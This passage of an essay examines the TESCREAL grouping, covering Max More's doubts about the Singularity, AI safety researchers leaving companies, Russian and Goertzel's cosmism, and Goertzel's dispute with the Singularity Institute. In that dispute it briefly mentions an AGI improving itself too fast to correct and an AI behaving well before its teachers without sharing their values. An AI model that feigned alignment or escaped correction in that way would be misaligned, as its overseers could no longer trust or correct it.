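The final disagreement is about the Singularity. In "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" (June 2025) and "The Non-Singular Singularity" (August 2025), More argued that companies, regulators and people's habits would slow the adoption of AI, so we should expect a surge of progress rather than an explosion. He also questioned whether human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence. Giulio Prisco, who met More through the Extropians list in the late 1990s, reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More doubts large language models will get us there. Prisco has moved in the other direction. He used to find the list's timelines unrealistically optimistic, but recent AI has made him far more hopeful about rapid progress.

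The force of More's doubts depends on which version of the Singularity he means. The Alignment Forum, following Yudkowsky, distinguishes three schools. Kurzweil's school holds that information technology improves exponentially, Vinge's holds that we cannot predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds arrive, and the mathematician I. J. Good's holds that an AI able to improve itself would soon far surpass us. Slow adoption is a good objection to Kurzweil's smooth curves but a weaker one to Good's scenario, which could happen inside one company's data centre before any customers had adopted anything.

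A reader of the August essay pointed out that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% in the following 35 years. A reply that appears to be More's agreed that recent trends give little support to the idea of smooth exponential growth, but noted that many enthusiasts expect a sudden break. AI has advanced quickly since then, which counts against his doubts about the technology more than his doubts about adoption. More founded Extropianism and is still an Extropian, though he rejects the belief that superhuman AI is coming soon. That belief therefore can't be a requirement of the movement, even if he turns out to be wrong about AI.

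### Should people worried about AI build it?

People who agree that AI could be catastrophic also disagreed with one another in 2026. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon said publicly that he had left Anthropic because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Unlike with earlier resignations, key staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Two days later Benton (2026), who was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

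Bengio's essay followed on 8 October. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, and told those who truly prioritise safety to leave their companies. He granted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough, and he rejected the companies' arguments that they must get there before China or a less moral competitor.

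Joe Carlsmith had made the opposite choice a year earlier. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he was taking a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

Much of this dispute is about what happens when someone leaves. If a less careful person takes the job and the company carries on as before, leaving may make things worse. If experienced researchers are hard to replace, or if their presence makes the company look safer than it is, staying may speed up the race. It also matters whether those who leave have somewhere useful to go. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build AI that is safe by design. 80,000 Hours, the Effective Altruist careers organisation, interviewed him about his proposal and noted his critics' objection that his version may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast.

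Brennan told Religion News Service that at many of the parties they go to, about half the guests believe the other half are "driving humanity extinct". These guests seem to belong to one movement, since they know each other and want the same thing from AI but disagree about how to get it. The wider AI safety movement doesn't have the same membership as the TESCREAL bundle. Andreessen is outside the safety movement, and people can join it without holding any of the seven ideologies. Bengio says he changed his mind because of ChatGPT.

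### Objections and replies

Brennan concedes that the acronym can help a confused outsider. Debates about AI in Silicon Valley rest on assumptions that people seldom state, for example that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. In the comparison with Republicans and Democrats, TESCREAL corresponds to liberal democracy, which both parties accept, rather than to a party. The distinction between premises and beliefs fits someone like Thorstad, who can join the debate about a Singularity to argue against it. It fits Yudkowsky and Andreessen less well, because Brennan's essay presents both as relying on the shared assumptions.

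Brennan has since described Andreessen differently, telling Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI "to be transformative the same way the internet was", while many AI safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make us immortal. This description is hard to reconcile with the essay, but if it is right, the two men share even less than the essay suggested.

Torres replies that these are disputes "among family members who share most everything else". Brennan partly agrees, saying that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran", and that many Rationalists and Effective Altruists dislike Andreessen because their views are so similar to his.

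In a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh made the more serious accusation that critics were promoting a theory in which Silicon Valley elites and a global network of institutions are invested in a toxic bundle of ideas. They shared some of the criticisms of those elites, but argued that the theory ignores the progressive wing of each philosophy. They seem not to have changed their minds, since the first topic listed for Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) was what is wrong with the acronym.

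The point about progressive wings is good, and Hughes himself is an example. The charge of conspiracy thinking is less convincing against Gebru and Torres, because a conspiracy theory normally involves secret coordination, and most of their evidence comes from published books, public grants and open archives. The charge applies better to some of the people who took up the term, such as the journalist Dave Troy, who urged readers to look at the ideologies through their "alignment with Eurasianism and Putin's agenda".

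Bentham's Bulldog accuses Torres of guilt by association. He imagines an opponent of democracy who invents "Demotism", an ideology of rule by the people that includes fascism, communism and democracy, and then blames democracy for the deaths the others caused. Anyone can group their target with something terrible, so this kind of argument could discredit anything. He is right that a failing in one ideology can't simply be blamed on the others. But his example doesn't show that the TESCREAL grouping is arbitrary. The people behind Rationalism and singularitarianism read each other's messages for years, and some were behind both, which is a better reason to group the two than a shared word like "people".

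Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, called TESCREAL "highly polemical" in an email to Religion News Service and objected that it leaves out parts of AI's history that don't fit its story. He blamed the lack of serious engagement with it on Gebru and Torres's habit of using social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres answered that the term is "relatively new" and that people are using it with "growing frequency". Torres also said that polemics were "in the eye of the beholder" and that there was good reason to be upset about a movement so dangerous and powerful. This reply doesn't answer Lazar's historical objection, since a widely used category can still be inaccurate. But his objection is mainly about influence, and other traditions may have shaped AI just as much even if the seven ideologies do form a unit.

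Torres's most ambitious reply is that the two sides picture nearly the same future. Many Effective Altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence and e/accs think it is, but in Torres's view their ultimate goal is the same: "to go out, colonize space, and to build a sprawling, multigalactic civilization".

"Identical" is too strong, because many Effective Altruists don't have this goal and Tomasik opposes it. Supporters of faster AI also disagree about what should become of human beings. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes Andreessen's hope of "becoming fully human", which is quite different from having no affinity for biological humans. But Yudkowsky, Bostrom and some e/accs do hope for similar futures, and an outsider might reasonably care more about that than about their timetables. If Torres is right that any attempt to realise this future will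 result in human extinction, the timing of the attempt makes little difference to the rest of us.

A legislator considering a ban on AI development needs to know who would support it. Yudkowsky would, but Verdon would not. Torres also supports a moratorium, as Brennan points out, so grouping people by policy would put Torres with Yudkowsky.

Whether the seven ideologies form one movement depends more on the policies their adherents support than on their distant goals, because members of a movement work together. Yudkowsky thinks Verdon's policy would destroy the future they both hope for. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who sees the ideologies as religious, compares such disputes to skirmishes between "sects or denominations". Catholics and Protestants were both Christian and hoped for the same heaven, but they were not allies in the Thirty Years' War.

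The science writer Adam Becker avoids this difficulty in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever* by grouping people by what they hope technology will do. He discusses Rationalists, Effective Altruists, longtermists and Kurzweil alongside accelerationists and the billionaires who want to settle space, and attributes to them an "ideology of technological salvation". He says they believe that technology can solve any problem, that growth must continue for ever, and that we should transcend our biological limits. He spends much of the book arguing that the futures they want are scientifically implausible. That criticism applies to anyone who shares these hopes, whether or not they belong to the same movement, but not to an Effective Altruist who only wants to buy malaria nets.

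## Cosmism as the hardest case

Cosmism is probably the least familiar of the seven ideologies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has "never in my life met a cosmist", and some forum readers who accept the rest of the grouping call its inclusion a stretch. The word can refer to a Russian tradition that began in the nineteenth century or to the philosophy that Goertzel set out in 2010. The C in TESCREAL stands for Goertzel's version.

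### The Russian cosmists

Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, thought that humanity had one task: to bring back to life everyone who had ever lived. As Jonathan Ratcliffe explains in The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks*, Fyodorov believed that we owe our parents life because they gave it to us, and that the same debt runs back through every generation. He expected science to find and recombine the atoms of the dead, though he never described the machinery. With everyone alive again, the Earth would be too crowded, so people would have to settle space and control the weather. Fyodorov was an Orthodox Christian, and he believed that God wanted people to do this work themselves.

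The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky was one of Fyodorov's students, though he claimed they never talked about space travel. He thought colonising space would perfect the human race. He also wanted to breed a superior species and exterminate everyone he considered unfit. His views connect eugenics to space settlement much more directly than Julian Huxley's essay does, but they support Torres's argument only if the modern ideologies drew on his ideas.

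"Russian cosmism" is itself a loose grouping. e-flux divides it into natural-scientific and religious-philosophical branches. Filosofia's *Cosmism* describes it as an influential trend in Russian philosophical discussions of the 1970s and 1980s, and adds that the word has come to mean a property of Russian philosophy as a whole. According to The Conversation's *Russian cosmism*, part of the country's elite now sees it as a distinctively Russian response to Western transhumanism. Ratcliffe finds no reason to believe that it influences Russian politics at all. But any Russians who promote it as an alternative to transhumanism would presumably object to an acronym that groups the two together.

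Genovese, in a chapter on "dark cosmism", argues that Fyodorov's ideas motivate much of today's techno-capitalism. If so, the Russian tradition would deserve a place in the bundle in its own right. *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) is weak evidence for Genovese's claim. Goertzel writes that he chose the word "cosmism" "basically for lack of a better one". In his short history of the term, he quotes Wikipedia on Tsiolkovsky, leaves out Fyodorov, and dates the Russian Cosmists to the mid-1800s, although Tsiolkovsky was born in 1857. Goertzel has a more personal link to the Russian tradition through Valentin Turchin, the Soviet-American computer scientist to whom he dedicated the book. They worked together in the late 1990s and early 2000s and talked about immortality and AI, but Goertzel says they never explicitly discussed cosmism.

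### What Goertzel believes

The book opens with "Ten Cosmist Convictions". Giulio Prisco drafted them for the Order of Cosmic Engineers' mailing list, and Goertzel edited and extended them. According to them, humans will merge with technology, build sentient AI, spread to the stars, live in virtual worlds if they choose, and eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". Prisco explained that "will" expresses an intention rather than a claim that any of this is inevitable.

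Goertzel then adds 27 principles of his own, which are much stranger. The first is panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of awareness. On this view even a rock is aware, and a person differs from it by containing far more complex networks of patterns. The second is that the universe as a whole quite likely has a mind too, which humans can appreciate about as well as a bacterium living in a person can appreciate that person's mind.

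The third principle, that we can usefully model the universe as a collection of patterns, supports Goertzel's case for mind uploading, which means transferring a mind from a brain to a computer or another substrate. If a mind is a set of patterns, a machine that reproduces those patterns has the same mind. In his example, the upload of a man called Bob Jones would be the same mind as Bob in the way that Bob at 4:15 is the same mind as Bob at 4:14. For people who worry that the original would die, he suggests replacing the brain one neuron at a time. He is less sure about rebuilding Bob from his writings and videos, because the copy might not feel like a continuation of Bob. He also thinks a human mind might soon stop being human without something like a human body.

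Goertzel also takes psychic powers seriously. He used to think they were about as likely to exist as not, but after reading a book by the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick, he put the odds at 90 to 10 in favour.

Goertzel writes that there is "no litmus test for Cosmism", and he counts as a cosmist anyone who agrees with a substantial part of the book and with its spirit. He says that perhaps nobody but himself will ever accept every principle, and admits that he may not agree with all of them in a month. The text did change as he worked on it. In January 2010, he wrote in *Some Cosmist Principles* (Goertzel, 2010) that everything has a form of awareness, and inferred from this that the universe probably does as well. In the book, he allowed that this awareness might be only "proto-awareness" and no longer presented the universal mind as a consequence.

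This definition weakens Habryka's remark. Someone who runs LessWrong has surely met people who want to upload their minds and settle the galaxy, and Goertzel might call many of them cosmists. Torres makes a similar point in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, arguing that transhumanists seldom use the label for the same reason that nobody bothers to call themselves a round-Earther. But Habryka's remark is still good evidence about the movement, because people who never call themselves cosmists or recognise each other as cosmists are not members of a cosmist movement, even if they want to upload their minds.

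### Which beliefs the others share

Many transhumanists, Extropians and singularitarians share cosmism's convictions about merging with technology, uploading and space. The closest things cosmism has to requirements are wanting a posthuman future and wanting to spread through space. Goertzel thought superhuman AI might arrive within a few decades, but wrote that cosmism would be relevant with or without a Singularity.

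Goertzel himself says that two of Cosmism's more unusual principles, panpsychism and the universal mind, are not central to transhumanism, though transhumanists don't reject them out of hand. None of the other five ideologies requires them either. Some Rationalists may be panpsychists, but few would probably give psychic powers odds of 90 to 10.

Brennan defines cosmism as "a near-synonym to extropianism". This is a fair description of the Ten Convictions but not of the rest of Goertzel's book. Extropianism also began with a strong commitment to free markets, while Goertzel deliberately avoids anything like a political platform.

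Torres instead calls modern cosmism "nearly identical to longtermism", except that longtermism has a more explicit ethical foundation in a form of utilitarianism. That is a very large difference, because longtermism is itself an ethical claim. Goertzel also wants a vast future, but he argues for it from the values of joy, growth and choice, and his book is mostly about how to live and what minds are.

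The two philosophies also differ on how cautious humanity should be. Ratcliffe reports that MacAskill wants humanity to spend many centuries reflecting before it does anything irreversible, such as spreading across the stars. Goertzel thinks growth always involves risk and that cosmists should manage the risk without letting fear hold them back.

Fyodorov would have disagreed with both the longtermists and Goertzel. Longtermists are concerned with people who have yet to be born, whereas Fyodorov believed we have a duty to the dead. His cosmism and Goertzel's both include resurrection and space travel, but Fyodorov insisted that nobody may remain dead, while Goertzel considers imposing immortality on the unwilling nearly as bad as imposing death.

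In defending the acronym, Torres proposes another condition for being a TESCREAList, the belief that we ought to create a posthuman species. Torres says that Gebru may not share this interpretation, and that they wouldn't count some Effective Altruists as TESCREALists. Goertzel easily meets the condition, so by this standard cosmism belongs in the bundle more clearly than Effective Altruism does.

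### Goertzel's connections

The strongest argument for including cosmism is the people involved. Goertzel became involved with transhumanists and singularitarians in the late 1990s, after years of working on AI mostly alone. By 2010 he was a board member and former chairman of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. Its press published his book, and Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist designer married to Max More, created the cover.

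His ties to the Extropians are a little less direct. He wrote about them in 2000, and in the manifesto he credits their institute as the first really active modern transhumanist organisation. Prisco's ties are clearer, since he met More through the Extropians list. In *Book Review* (Prisco, July 2010), he called the manifesto the "real, visionary, wonderful, space-opera like transhumanism" that people had discussed on that list in the 1990s. He had resigned from the transhumanist association's board in 2008 because he found it too moderate. For Prisco, at least, cosmism was a return to what transhumanism used to be.

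Torres says Yudkowsky hired Goertzel "to work at his Singularity Institute". Goertzel gives his title as Director of Research, a more senior post than Torres's wording suggests. In the manifesto he calls himself the "former" director, so he had left the position by mid-2010.

Goertzel also popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". According to Torres, he got it from Shane Legg, his former employee, who later co-founded DeepMind. Before the manifesto came out, Goertzel edited a book called *Artificial General Intelligence* and two more with the phrase in their titles.

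One passage in the manifesto is unusually good evidence for part of the bundle, because in it an insider approvingly groups the first four ideologies in TESCREAL. Thirteen years before the acronym, Goertzel listed cosmism, singularitarianism, Extropianism, transhumanism and a few other names as "futuristic memes" that all get at the same emerging network of ideas. He left the differences to "future sociologists with too much time on their hands" and warned against petty sectarianism. He didn't include Rationalism or Effective Altruism, although both existed by then in some form.

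Goertzel considers transhumanism a broad category that covers many worldviews, including cosmism. His online reading list, *Radical Futurism for Newbies*, accordingly puts the Ten Convictions under "Transhumanism", next to an essay by More. Extropianism is another variety of transhumanism, so the acronym contains the general category and two of its members.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's role at the Singularity Institute doesn't show that he agreed with it. The manifesto includes the line "Transhuman AGI? Bring it on!", though he adds that people should first design it with proper values in mind. He argues that a benevolent committee in charge of the world's technology would be right to go slowly. But no such committee exists, and many developers work for armies, so he sees a strong argument for well-meaning researchers to move fast. He doubts that anyone could guarantee human welfare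 forever after a Singularity, and expects early AGI systems to help us understand the problem.

In October 2010 Goertzel criticized his former colleagues in a blog post titled "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The Scary Idea was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably cause human extinction. He couldn't find a full argument for this in print, so he put one together from what people at the institute had told him. In his reconstruction, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about us. Human values are complicated and fragile, so an AGI that had them only roughly right could still go badly wrong. An AGI might also improve itself too quickly for anyone to correct it.

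Goertzel replied that nobody would build a mind by picking one at random. He planned to teach a young AI much as one teaches a child, and he saw no proof that its values would then drift into something terrible. He thought a sudden leap in intelligence was possible but unlikely to come early. He accepted that AGI could be dangerous but objected to the claim that disaster was the probable result. He took the same position in a 2012 LessWrong dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, arguing that nobody had shown a destructive superintelligence to be likely.

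The last step of the institute's argument needs more support than a list of things that could go wrong. But Goertzel's confidence in teaching also needs support, because an AI could learn to behave well in front of its teachers without sharing their values.

This dispute is mostly about probabilities, and the two sides are closer on ultimate values. In an imaginary choice between a static, fascist world run by humans and a joyful, free world without them, Goertzel prefers the world without humans. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. Most people would find both answers shocking, and their similarity supports Torres's claim that these writers share an unusual picture of what matters. But sharing that picture doesn't make Goertzel and Yudkowsky allies, just as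 it doesn't make Yudkowsky and Verdon allies.

### Dropping the letter

Torres argues that nobody can fully explain the race to build superintelligent AI without all seven ideologies, and challenges critics such as Seth Lazar to try. If we leave out cosmism, the explanation still includes Goertzel, because he chaired a transhumanist organisation and directed research at a singularitarian one. It also still includes Legg, DeepMind and the term AGI. Goertzel started writing his cosmist manifesto in mid-2009, after the phrase "artificial general intelligence" had already appeared on the covers of his books, so the manifesto can't have caused him to popularise it. He had held many of its ideas for decades, so they may have motivated his work on AI, but he shared the ones most relevant to AI with other transhumanists.

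Without cosmism, the bundle would lose panpsychism, the universal mind and a distant connection to Russia. Some people in Silicon Valley talk about spreading the light of consciousness or waking up the universe, but this language may not come from cosmism. Kurzweil wrote about the universe waking up in *The Singularity Is Near*, five years before the manifesto.

Other letters would be harder to remove. Extropianism provided the mailing list where many of the main figures met, and Effective Altruism brought a separate tradition of ethics and hundreds of millions of dollars.

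If a complete list should include every ideology in the family, even those that explain little, as a defender could argue, then seven is too few. David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wrote his own manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, about using biotechnology to abolish suffering. He is as well connected as Goertzel, but the acronym has no letter for his philosophy.

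Cosmism's small beginnings don't disqualify it as an ideology. Extropianism also started small, though it grew into an active movement. Cosmism had at least two committed adherents in 2010, Goertzel and Prisco, since Prisco wrote that there was "not one word" in the book he disagreed with. They still differed slightly about what Cosmism was. Goertzel said it was not a religion, while Prisco wanted to make it a "meta-religion" where science and religion could meet.

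At the end of the manifesto, Goertzel asks how cosmists might organize. He suggests a loose confederation, perhaps as a special-interest group inside Humanity+, and mentions the Order of Cosmic Engineers and a similar group called the Turing Church, calling both "tiny futurist splinter groups". He predicts that there will never be a cosmist church "of any size or influence". Goertzel is well connected enough to give his book a place in the history of transhumanism, but by his own account the cosmist movement was still a hope.
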